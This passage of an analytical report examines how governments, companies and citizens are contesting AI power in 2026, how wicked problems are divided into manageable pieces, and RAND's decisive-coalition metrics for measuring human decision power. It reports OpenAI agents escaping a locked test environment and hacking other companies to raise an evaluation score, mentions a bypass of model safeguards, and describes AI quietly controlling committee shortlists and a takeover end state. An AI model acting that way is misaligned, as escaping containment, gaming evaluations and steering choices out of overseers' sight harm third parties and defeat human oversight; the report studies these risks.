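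People are contesting both kinds of power, most visibly over the making of AI. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and that states keep the right to go further. The signatories included Common Cause, which campaigns for more accountable government, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. On Roberts's diagram, power that is dispersed and contested leads to competition. In 2026, however, people tried all three strategies at once, mostly on other harms from AI.

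### Authority: withdrawing two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate these users from the rest, so it switched off both models for everyone.

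The department was worried about misuse because researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, which would let a user find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported a wider concern in Washington that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Two weeks after the order, the department let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

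Anthropic withdrew its best products on the day of the order, which is the speed that Roberts expects of authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no such review was necessary.

The disadvantages appeared just as quickly. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that this left the industry and the public guessing what the threat was and whether other companies' models would be next. Some people suspected the government was singling out Anthropic, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary", because the government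 had neither run a formal test nor set a threshold for danger.

The legal basis was also doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that it lacked them. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic had obeyed it, but an authoritative strategy in Roberts's sense requires the other parties to accept that the decision belongs to the authority, and they clearly did not.

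The order did not address gradual disempowerment, but it shows that a government could still overrule a leading AI company within hours. That is some reassurance to anyone who fears that states have already lost control. It is less reassuring about citizens' control, since they could not read the order and had no part in it. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models and again declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

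### Authority: the bills before Congress

Legislation could give such powers a clearer basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

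The SAFE AI draft comes closest to addressing gradual disempowerment. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In effect, the government could ban AI research that runs without people. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Only one Republican backs the draft.

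A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is about collecting information. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let federal evaluators ask companies to estimate how much of their AI development work nobody reviews. Those estimates would directly measure how much work people have handed over to AI, but only inside the companies that make it. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with one of those companies' models would not have to report anything under the bill.

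*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. Violating the ban would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the bill's summary. Kulveit and colleagues were concerned instead with a loss of influence that no machine plans. The bill's other definition of superintelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, is more relevant to their concern, because banning such systems would rule out the technology that could replace people most widely. Simpler software, such as Trelleborg's, could still replace some people.

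### Competition between companies

Competition among AI companies contributes to the problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but one that slows down alone falls behind.

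The pressure is strong, but a serious enough scare can make one company pause, at least for a while. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and had been a leading advocate of rapid progress, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

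This race is hardly a coping strategy in Roberts's sense, because the companies are competing to lead in AI, not for the right to define gradual disempowerment and deal with it. Lawsuits and lobbying are closer to what she meant.

### Competition in court and among inspectors

A state or an injured person who sues an AI company asks a court to decide what the company owes the public. Ball thought in 2025 that courts could handle some harms reasonably well. For example, if a model got out of its testing environment and started defrauding strangers, he thought its developer should probably be liable. OpenAI's agents did something similar the following year.

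Ball objected to making developers pay when customers misuse their models, which he compared to suing a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone. He also doubted that courts would produce good rules, because most cases are dismissed or settled without setting a precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Victims receive only about half of the money awarded, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries passes on an estimated 85%. Ball was arguing for an alternative, so he had reason to emphasize these faults, but he also acknowledged that case law can adapt to harms as they appear.

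Lawsuits are even less suited to gradual disempowerment, because they require an injured person and a defendant whose conduct caused the injury. Someone who loses a job to software has usually suffered no legal wrong. If the harm is structural, no single company caused it, so there is no obvious defendant.

Under Ball's alternative, the government would authorise several private bodies to inspect AI companies. A company that chose to join one and met its standard of care could not be sued over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of inspection, and because joining is voluntary, the scheme would also compete with the existing system. Roberts thought competition produces new ideas, and several inspectors could try methods that a single regulator might never consider. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient inspector,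 and Ball includes safeguards against that.

He designed the scheme mainly to prevent physical harm and loss of property, but thought other harms, such as algorithmic bias, could be added if the public wanted. He also expected that society might need an altogether different system after the transition to advanced AI, which is when gradual disempowerment would matter most.

### Collaboration on the pace of AI

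The most prominent attempt at collaboration in 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces the letter and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted a way to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a slowdown now.

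They gave the prisoner's dilemma as their reason, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Ball, by then an OpenAI employee, signed it and said that it would be negligent not to have a plan. The signatories were still a small minority of the workforce, at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, by a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Zvi noted that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

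The letter attracted signatures partly because it left the problem vague. Zvi, who supports it, thought the phrase "emerging risks" was ambiguous on purpose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that readers would think of models breaking out of secure environments while signatories might mean machines replacing humanity. This resembles a situation Roberts described in 2018, in which people agree on a solution but not on the problem it solves. People will have to face that disagreement when somebody must decide whether it is time to slow down.

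In September the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI went further. In a letter, they called on the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). One obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, raised this concern, and Ball had argued the year before that companies would need the government or a private body as a go-between even to share safety information.

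Independent evaluators could also share some of the companies' power. Several companies have voluntarily committed to letting outsiders see more of their work. The coalition that wrote to the Senate welcomed these commitments but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has now given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and the SAFE AI draft would impose government evaluators on them. The arrangements are therefore moving from collaboration towards authority, much as Roberts would predict when the weaker party cannot rely on the stronger one's goodwill. Under either strategy, evaluators would learn little about how many people a model had replaced, because they examine what it can do.

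Citizens had no part in any of these arrangements. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should be democratic, and that this is impossible if the public lacks the necessary information. Gruetzemacher's platform for worldwide dialogue was meant to include everyone. But in the environmental studies by Rose and colleagues, participants' power mattered more reliably than discussion, which suggests that a consultation the companies can ignore may change little.

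Slower development would affect gradual disempowerment only indirectly. Institutions would have more time to adapt, but employers could keep replacing people with existing models. The letter is more relevant because its signatories could face, on a small scale, the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone. The signatories had influence because their employers needed them, and they were worried about the automation of AI research, which for many of them is their own work. A company that could do without its researchers would have less reason to listen to their petitions.

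### When power passes to AI

Roberts assumes that the parties to a problem are people who will still have some power after the dispute ends. In her rural community, a developer who loses a fight over golf courses still owns land and can try again next year. If AI takes over more work and decisions, the strategy people use to deal with the problem may itself reduce their power.

Roberts gives speed and knowledge as reasons to hand decisions to experts, and a government might hand them to an AI system for the same reasons. Roberts worried that citizens would stop learning about the problem, but with AI, officials could stop learning about it too. Congress took back its power over military base closures by refusing to authorise another round, which it could do because its members still understood what they had delegated. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, officials no longer understand the system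 well enough to change it. They would still have the legal right to take back control but might not dare to use it.

Competition has a more direct effect, because the fear of losing to rivals is a reason to delegate to AI. Power could keep moving from one company or party to another, as Roberts hoped, while all of them handed more of it to AI.

Collaboration depends on each party having something the others need, as the aid organisations in Afghanistan did. Workers and voters whom the economy and the state no longer needed would have little to offer. Roberts also thought people "fail into collaboration" after seeing authority and competition go wrong. But in the gradual scenario the early adopters of AI do well, so the failures that might persuade people to collaborate would come late, possibly after they had lost the power to insist on it.

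This argument is about the future, because in all the cases from 2026 people issued the orders, drafted the bills and signed the letters. Jedlička would add that people can see the danger coming and act while they still have power, as the July signatories were trying to do. The difficulty is serious only if delegation gets far enough, in enough places, before people recognise it.

### Whether AI could strengthen citizens

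AI could also give people more influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, "AI delegates" that would represent people's interests and still keep up with other AI. People might use such tools in all three strategies.

Under an authoritative strategy, AI could help people check what the authorities are doing. Current AI could probably describe in plain language what Trelleborg's welfare program did and which rules led to a refusal, which the union economist could not learn from the code. Under a competitive strategy, AI could let a union or a small campaign afford research and legal drafting that only large companies can pay for now. This would matter in court, where cost deters many people from suing. Under a collaborative strategy, software could help thousands of people list and sort issues as the participants in the Islamabad workshop did. Gruetzemacher's platform,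 a distant hope in 2018, now looks technically feasible.

However, governments and companies will have the same tools, and probably better ones. A few companies also make the most capable AI, so citizens would depend on some of the organisations they were trying to hold to account. A delegate may need to act without asking in order to keep up with other AI systems, and a person who cannot follow what it does has handed one more decision to AI. Kulveit and colleagues ask for delegates that are both loyal and competitive, but it is uncertain whether anyone can build them.

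Even a perfect delegate might not restore people's influence. If people lose it because they cannot keep up with complicated institutions, better tools could restore much of it. But if nobody needs their work, taxes or consent any more, a tool that helps them argue will not give others a reason to listen. For example, Trelleborg's applicants might understand exactly why the program refused them and still be unable to make the city change the rules.

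## How a manageable piece is cut out of a wicked problem

Roberts's three strategies determine who deals with a wicked problem. People can also choose to work on only part of the problem. A city that cannot end poverty can measure how long applicants wait for a benefit payment and try to halve the wait. Writers on wicked problems call this "taming", but they also use the word for handing a problem to fewer people, which has different effects.

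### Two kinds of taming

In 2000 Roberts used "taming" to mean taming by authority, in which fewer people decide but the problem stays as large as it was. A minister who takes sole charge of a country's drugs policy still has to deal with addiction, smuggling and overdoses. In taming by partition, people cut out a piece of the problem that they can define and measure. C. West Churchman, who reported Rittel's early ideas in 1967, called this "carving off" a piece. The number of people who decide need not change. For example, a village might hold an open meeting about everything wrong with its roads and agree only to fill the potholes outside the school.

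Governments usually cut out a piece of a wicked problem and assign it to an office in one step. *Coping, taming or solving* (Daviter, 2017) treats this as one strategy and explains why governments use it. Ministries are already divided by expertise and legal responsibility, so officials tend to cut a problem to fit an existing department. They ask which office could take it on now rather than what knowledge it requires. The chosen office then gets the right to define the piece as well as to work on it.

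The distinction between taming by authority and taming by partition is still useful, and Roberts herself kept it in 2018, because the two fail in different ways. Taming by authority fails when the losing side refuses to accept the decision, whereas taming by partition can fail even if everyone accepts it, because the piece may be too closely tied to the rest of the problem. The villagers may all agree to repair the potholes, for example, and then find that the repaired road attracts faster traffic past the school.

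### Five choices before any calculation

People make several choices when they cut a manageable piece out of a wicked problem, often without noticing. Jeff Conklin, a consultant who trains groups to work on such problems, gives an example in *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity* (2005) that helps to separate these choices. A town is worried about violence in its schools.

To cut a manageable piece out of the problem of school violence, a town first has to choose a boundary. It might include only the school premises, or also the streets nearby or the pupils' homes. Then it has to define violence. An injury surely counts, but a threat or a shove may not. It also has to pick a measure, such as the number of injuries staff record each term, and make somebody responsible, perhaps the school board or the police. Finally, because wicked problems have no natural stopping point, the town has to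 choose one, such as a full year without an injury.

The choice of measure can determine in advance whether a policy is judged a success. Rittel and Webber imagined a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests rise, and so do offences, though slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Using the same figures, supporters can cite the arrests as success or say that crime would have risen faster without the new officers, while critics can point out that crime has increased.

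The choice of responsible body matters for a similar reason. Rittel and Webber remarked that members of an organisation tend to see problems at a level below their own, so a police chief asked about the problems of the police will probably request better equipment. If the town makes the police responsible for school violence, it should expect a proposal for guards and scanners, whereas a health department would probably see the problem differently.

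Once the town has made these choices, it can use an optimisation model to find the best option. Suppose it can afford either metal detectors or a mentoring scheme, and it somehow knows how many violent incidents there would be each year under each option. The figures are invented.

| | On school grounds | In nearby streets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| With metal detectors | 10 | 45 | 55 |
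| With mentoring | 30 | 15 | 45 |

If the town counts only incidents on school grounds, the detectors do better, with 10 incidents to mentoring's 30. If it also counts the streets, mentoring does better, with 45 to the detectors' 55. The arithmetic is correct both times, and a better computer would not help the town choose. This is why Rittel and Webber said the wicked part is setting up the model. In their account, operations research, the discipline that builds such models, becomes usable only after people have made the most important decisions and so have already tamed the problem.

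The model may still be useful. If the townspeople see both columns, they can tell that their argument is about the streets, which is easier to discuss than violence in general. The danger is that someone will choose one column and show people only that one.

Some evidence suggests that people cannot make all these choices well at the start. Conklin describes a 1980s study in which expert designers of integrated circuits thought aloud as they designed an elevator control system for an office building, a task new to them. Textbooks advised them to understand the problem before looking for solutions, but they jumped to detailed solutions almost immediately, went back to the problem, and were still revising their understanding of it late in the session. For example, they might decide to send idle elevators to the ground floor and then realise that one waiting there was enough. Conklin thinks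 the result applies to nearly all problem solving. A study of individuals doing an exercise is limited support for such a broad claim, but it suggests that people who fix a definition early miss some of what they would have learned from the work.

### Conklin's six ways of taming

Conklin lists six ways in which organisations tame wicked problems, one for each of the six traits by which he recognises them.

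People may lock down the definition of a wicked problem by declaring that one piece of it, or a related problem, is the whole problem, and then resist all attempts to change that definition. A town could replace "reduce violence" with "install metal detectors at every school entrance", which is a tame task. Software companies do something similar when they freeze a list of requirements. An organisation may also assert that it has solved the problem. Conklin's example is a government that answers a United Nations demand to destroy its weapons of mass destruction by announcing that it has done so. Or people may treat the problem as the same as an earlier one and ignore the differences, as generals do when they fight a new war as if it were the last one.

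Others give up on finding a good solution, follow orders and hope that someone will fix the faults later. Still others declare that there are only a few options, often two. Conklin, writing during the Iraq war, parodied this as a choice between attacking Iraq and letting terrorists take over the world.

The remaining method, setting objective measures of success, is the most respectable and probably the most important for AI policy. The town could count deaths and injuries on school property and declare success when the count reaches zero. Conklin argues that this also locks down the definition, because whatever people measure becomes the official problem. He writes that "whatever is not measured is then free to absorb the real problem". In his scenario, the count on school grounds falls to zero while violence just outside the gates rises sharply.

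The count can fail in two ways. The violence may move outside the boundary, so that the count is accurate but covers too little. Or the count may become unreliable because the people judged by it also produce it. A head teacher whose job depends on the figures has a reason to call a fight horseplay. A wider boundary would deal with the first fault, but the town would need someone else to do the counting to fix the second. The weapons example shows the second fault most clearly, since the government accused of having the weapons supplies the evidence that they are gone.

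Only some of the six taming methods cut a piece out of the problem. People who announce success or give up have merely stopped working on it. Conklin nonetheless concludes that taming in general fails in the long run, because the wicked problem comes back in another form or gets worse. He gives examples but does not compare tamed problems with similar ones that people left whole. His book also promotes an alternative, the dialogue mapping that Gruetzemacher recommended for AI.

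His own advice also allows for dividing up the problem. He warns against endless study, citing a company that compared two strategies for so long that the one it chose was no longer viable. He wants people to make decisions, launch pilot programmes and test prototypes. A pilot also deals with only a piece of the problem, but it differs from the taming he condemns because the people running it expect to change their definition of the problem when they see the results.

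### How governments divide problems

In *Wicked Problems in Public Policy* (2022), the political scientist Brian Head lists seven common ways that democratic governments respond to wicked problems. They range from denial and coercion to collaboration, and governments often combine them. In one, which he calls "compartmentalised micro-management", officials split a large problem into projects, each with its own target and performance indicators. For example, they respond to a failing health system by building clinics or training more staff, and to floods made worse by climate change by strengthening bridges and building seawalls.

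Head objects that projects tend to address one visible symptom, and that the parts of a large problem affect each other, so repairing them separately may not improve the whole. He cites the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, who wrote in 1974 that treating transport, health, crime and education separately seemed to make cities worse overall. In *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (2019), Head makes the stricter claim that breaking a wicked problem into elements and reassembling them as small projects does not properly tame it.

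But Head also thinks that dividing a problem is understandable and often productive. People who cannot agree about climate policy may still agree about a bridge. Small successes can teach a government what works and build support for going further, particularly if they belong to a plan for deeper change. The seawall may protect a town well, and engineers can check that it does, but it has no effect on the warming that raises the sea. That is no reason to leave the town unprotected, but the wall should not be counted as progress against climate change. It could even slow that progress if the voters it protects lost interest in cutting emissions.

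### Coping, taming and solving

Daviter distinguishes three ways a government can respond to a wicked problem. It can try to solve the whole problem, tame it by reducing it to something manageable, or cope with it by responding piecemeal, in a way that reflects how uncertain and disputed the problem is. Roberts uses "coping" more broadly, for all her strategies. Daviter thinks taming is the most widely practised approach and the one with the least theory behind it.

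Most scholars say that wicked problems cannot be solved, but Daviter finds that many of their recommendations amount to attempts to solve them. They want governments to include every affected group or to coordinate all departments from the centre, and they seldom say how much inclusion or coordination would be enough. Daviter collects evidence that both are difficult. When Sweden gave local interests a larger part in managing large carnivores, researchers found that the quality of discussion got worse. After the attacks of 2001, the United States put much of its emergency work under the new Department of Homeland Security. The focus on terrorism took attention from other dangers and, according to several studies, left the country less well prepared.

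Taming and coping are easy to confuse because both divide the work. A government that tames drug use might make it a crime and hand it to the police, as many have. The problem then has one definition and one set of indicators, and the police can act at once with their existing powers. A government that copes might let the police, doctors and social workers each act on their own understanding of the problem, even where these conflict. They would not have to agree on a final goal, since it is enough to move away from obvious harms. They would expect to revise what they do, and a good policy would be one whose mistakes are quickly noticed and corrected.

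The benefits of taming are mostly administrative. Officials know who is responsible, need less coordination between departments and can move quickly. But they understand the problem less well, because they set aside rival views of it without exploring them. Under criminalisation, arrests and prison numbers may rise sharply without showing that the problem has been solved, and imprisonment may do harm of its own.

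Daviter asks when each of the three approaches is justified rather than which is best, and his answers are tentative. Coping depends on trial and error, so it makes sense when people can notice and correct errors in time, but it is a bad choice when a mistake could be irreversible. Trying to deal with the whole problem may be unavoidable when it is indivisible, as in urban planning, where a city may have few alternatives to involving everyone. He thinks drug abuse, forced migration and food safety are complicated and connected to many other issues but not indivisible, so partial responses to them can be reasonable.

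He mainly warns about taming, which he says is likely to produce unpredictable results if the problem is indivisible or poorly understood. He accepts that taming may be justified in many circumstances but says that policy analysts have few established ways to identify them. Scholars also disagree about coping. Some recommend it where options are well understood and officials can monitor the consequences, while others reply that a problem with those features is hardly wicked. This objection is weaker than it sounds if a wicked problem can contain pieces that have those features.

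### Degrees of wickedness

Dividing a wicked problem to tame it makes sense only if some pieces are less wicked than the whole. If every piece of poverty were as disputed and unpredictable as poverty itself, dividing it would only turn one wicked problem into several. Rittel and Webber's simplified division of problems into tame and wicked is little help here.

Conklin thought most problems were wicked to some degree. Landing a person on the Moon and bringing them home had wicked parts, but the goal never changed and everyone could tell whether the astronauts had returned. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, developed the idea into a grid. One axis is whether decision-makers know both the problem and the solution, only the problem, or neither. The other is whether the people involved share both knowledge and interests, hold different parts of the knowledge but want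 much the same thing, or hold different parts of the knowledge and have conflicting interests. The nine combinations run from tame to very wicked.

*Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), a briefing from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, summarises the conditions that make a problem more wicked. They include a technically intractable subject, facts that nobody can find out, and parties powerful enough to overwhelm the others. John Alford and Head object to treating wickedness as all or nothing because it implies that a government must either transform everything or accept defeat. They would judge a government by whether it makes progress.

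Two frameworks from 2026 apply the same idea in ways that help divide a problem into parts. Lazo, Kerstens and Greco, whose work is described in ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), rate problems by how complex the underlying system is and how much the people involved disagree. Their examples come from the COVID-19 pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was fairly tame. Allocating hospital resources was hard to calculate, but people broadly agreed on the aim. Rules on working from home were easier to understand but more disputed. Planning for the pandemic's effects on mental health was difficult in both respects. A single wicked problem thus contained parts of all four types, and a town could organise food deliveries without settling the argument about lockdowns. *Voorbij 'wicked problems'*, from TNO Vector, part of the Dutch research organisation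 TNO, notes that many existing approaches pay more attention to differences between people than to the system. Roberts's approach is one of these.

The other framework comes from María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London. In *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026), she asks whether people understand what causes what, and whether they agree on goals and trade-offs. She adds coupling, meaning how strongly a change in one piece affects the others. Coupling can make any problem more wicked because each link to another system brings in new uncertainties and stakeholders.

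Her tame example is software that turns the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most electricity. The goal is clear, the physics is well understood, operators can measure the result and reverse any change, and little outside the farm depends on it. AI that manages fertiliser, water and pests on farms is at the other extreme. It does well on yields and efficiency, but large commercial farms gain most from it, so it may speed up a shift towards large single-crop farming that squeezes out smallholders. A test on one field would not detect this. The two systems may look equally technical to an engineer, but they differ mainly in the setting in which they are used.

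Some critics think a scale does not rescue the concept. The political scientist Robert Hoppe, cited by Head, argues that intractability comes from how political actors behave, not from the problem itself. If so, a piece is tame only as long as people treat it that way. Head notes that politicians can, for example, turn a well-defined issue into a stand-in for a larger quarrel. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (Newman and Head, 2017) makes a related point about climate change, genetically modified food and fracking. Scientific knowledge is central to these debates, but more information alone is unlikely to resolve them. Anyone who cuts out a technical piece should therefore check from time to time that it is still tame.

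The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos argue in *The wicked, wicked problems* (Institute for Futures Studies) that "wicked" is a dramatic label with no clear conditions for its use, and that it rests on an outdated view of what social science can do. Their example is the work of Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. This is a fair criticism of Rittel and Webber, who predicted that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". The example also supports cutting out a manageable piece of a problem, because researchers can use a field experiment to test whether one measure, such as a tutoring programme, changes one outcome they chose beforehand, without first settling what poverty is.

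### Six questions for testing a piece

A useful test should not depend on whether someone calls a problem wicked. Each of the following six questions draws on conditions that one or more of these writers think important, though none of them proposes the six as a set.

1. **Do the parties agree on the problem?** They need to agree about the piece, not about everything around it. Roberts, Alford and Head, and Pérez-Ortiz all treat agreement as a main dividing line.
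2. **Is there a measure that the measured party does not control?** This follows from Conklin's warning about asserting success. Without such a measure, people may improve the figures and leave the problem as it was.
3. **Do effects show soon enough to correct?** Daviter's account of coping depends on this. If the damage appears 20 years later, the people responsible will have repeated the mistake many times.
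4. **Can the step be undone?** Rittel and Webber thought that actions on wicked problems always leave traces. But some are much easier to reverse than others, and a wind turbine can turn back.
5. **Does some body have authority?** Somebody must be able to act on the piece, and the others must accept that it may. Otherwise the piece returns to Roberts's question of who decides.
6. **Is coupling to the rest weak?** If it is strong, success on the piece says little about the whole, and may even harm it.

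Adding up the answers as a score would be a mistake. People can sometimes turn a "no" into a "yes", for instance by appointing an outside body to do the counting or by creating an authority, as the US Congress did for military bases. Making effects appear sooner or weakening the coupling is much harder. The answers also interact. An irreversible step is less worrying if its effects are well known, and much more worrying if they take decades to appear.

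The town with the violent schools can try the test on one piece of its problem, reducing injuries on school premises by putting metal detectors at the entrances. The parties probably agree on this goal, since parents who blame poverty and parents who blame bad discipline both want children to be safe at school. If staff record the injuries, the schools control the count, so the town should compare it with hospital records. Injuries are probably common enough to show a change within a year or two, but deaths are too rare, and a year without any might be luck.

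The town can remove the detectors later, though it can't recover the money or the time pupils spent queuing for a search each morning. The school board has clear authority over the entrances. But this piece may be too closely coupled to the rest of the problem. If the violence moves to the streets, as in Conklin's scenario, the schools will report success while as many children get hurt as before.

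The town could widen the boundary and count injuries to pupils anywhere in town, so that violence that moved from the playground to the bus stop would still be counted. But the school board has no authority over bus stops, so the police and the council would have to join in, and they may not agree with the board about what causes the violence. A wider boundary therefore deals better with coupling but makes authority and agreement harder to secure. Rittel and Webber noticed the same trade-off between how broadly people define a problem and how easily they can act on it. The town might instead keep the detectors under the school board and ask the hospital to count injured pupils wherever they were hurt. The board would then have a piece small enough to manage, and the town could use the hospital's count to see whether the violence had moved.

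## Measuring how much humans still decide

The town with the violent schools could ask its hospital to count injured pupils, but nobody keeps a comparable count of the decisions that people still make. Existing statistics such as labour's share of national income and voter turnout could hold steady in a country whose officials approved whatever an AI system suggested. Researchers have recently tried to find better measures. Some record who has the formal power to decide, and others record how people behave when an AI system offers to decide for them.

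### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures formal power using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make joint decisions. Moon and Boudreaux are researchers at RAND, a nonprofit American research institute. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. In a parliament of 100 where 51 votes pass a law, any 60 members form a decisive coalition, but nine of them could leave without changing the result. Any 51 members form a minimal coalition, because they would no longer have enough votes if one of them left.

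Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows, roughly, which groups can settle a choice and how widely that power is spread. Minimal coalition size is the number of members needed to settle a choice. The composition of minimal coalitions shows whether those members are people, AI systems or a mixture. The metrics don't depend on what the group is deciding, so they could in principle describe a court, a company board and a welfare office.

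They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human influence. In human disenfranchisement, automation leaves fewer people making decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and in effect join the group that decides. In AI agenda control, the system has no vote but influences which options reach the people who do.

Trelleborg's welfare program shows why more than one metric is necessary. Before the program, one caseworker could settle a monthly reapplication. Afterwards, the program settled about a third of them. The minimal coalition for those cases still had one member, but that member was now a program instead of a person.

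### A committee of five

A committee that decides by majority vote illustrates the metrics. If it has five members, any of the ten possible groups of three can settle a choice. Suppose the committee gives some of its seats to AI systems.

| Seats held by AI | Size of a minimal coalition | All-human | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
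| 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With *h* human members, there are *h*(*h* − 1)(*h* − 2)/6 ways to choose three people, and this is the number of all-human minimal coalitions. The first AI seat cuts that number from ten to four, although a single vote can't decide anything alone. With two AI seats, the three remaining people can still pass a proposal without an AI vote, but only if they all agree, while the AI members need just one person to join them. With three AI seats, the AI members can pass anything on their own, and the two remaining people need at least one AI vote. The minimal coalition size is three in every case.

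That metric would register a different change. If the committee abolished two of its five human seats and gave none to AI, it would still be entirely human, but the size of a minimal coalition would fall from three people to two, because two votes out of three would be enough.

The table may understate the influence of AI members, because it treats them as separate voters. Two copies of the same model would probably vote the same way. Suppose each person votes by tossing a coin. A single AI member is on the winning side 11 times out of 16, like everyone else. Two AI members that always vote together win 7 times out of 8, and each person then wins only 5 times out of 8. Real committees don't vote at random, but anyone auditing one should ask whether its AI members come from the same supplier.

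### When AI draws up the shortlist

Now suppose people hold all five seats, and an AI system chooses which options they see. The committee has a grant to spend on a playground, a library or a bus shelter. Two members rank the playground first, then the library, then the shelter. Two rank the library first, then the shelter, then the playground. The fifth ranks the shelter first, then the playground, then the library.

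The AI lists two of the three projects, and the committee votes:

- Between the playground and the library, the playground wins by three votes to two.
- Between the library and the shelter, the library wins by four to one.
- Between the shelter and the playground, the shelter wins by three to two.

Any of the three projects can win, depending on which one the AI leaves out. The members vote freely each time, and counting seats still gives ten minimal coalitions, all human. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

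Treating the AI that writes the shortlist as a participant can repair the count. No project can win unless the AI lists it, so every minimal coalition now consists of three people and the AI, and none is all-human. But this repair requires someone to notice that the AI writes the shortlist. An auditor could also slip a few discarded options back into the shortlist at random and record how often the committee chooses one.

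Human clerks have always had this kind of power, and my example would work just as well with a scheming town clerk. But a committee can ask its clerk what the shortlist leaves out, and other committees have other clerks, whereas one program might write the shortlists for thousands of committees.

### The end state

In the extreme case of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every decisive coalition contains a minimal one, so this group's members all belong to every decisive coalition. Each member can block any choice, and nobody outside the group can affect any result.

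This describes concentrated power in general. It fits a human dictator, but also a committee of five people who must decide everything unanimously, and hardly anyone would call that committee disempowered. Whether the end state means a loss of human influence depends on who belongs to the coalition and how many people live under its decisions. The composition metric therefore matters most, and a falling number of coalitions is a warning only when read alongside it.

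Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from an end state controlled by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take it. And removing systems from so many institutions at once would be costly and complicated.

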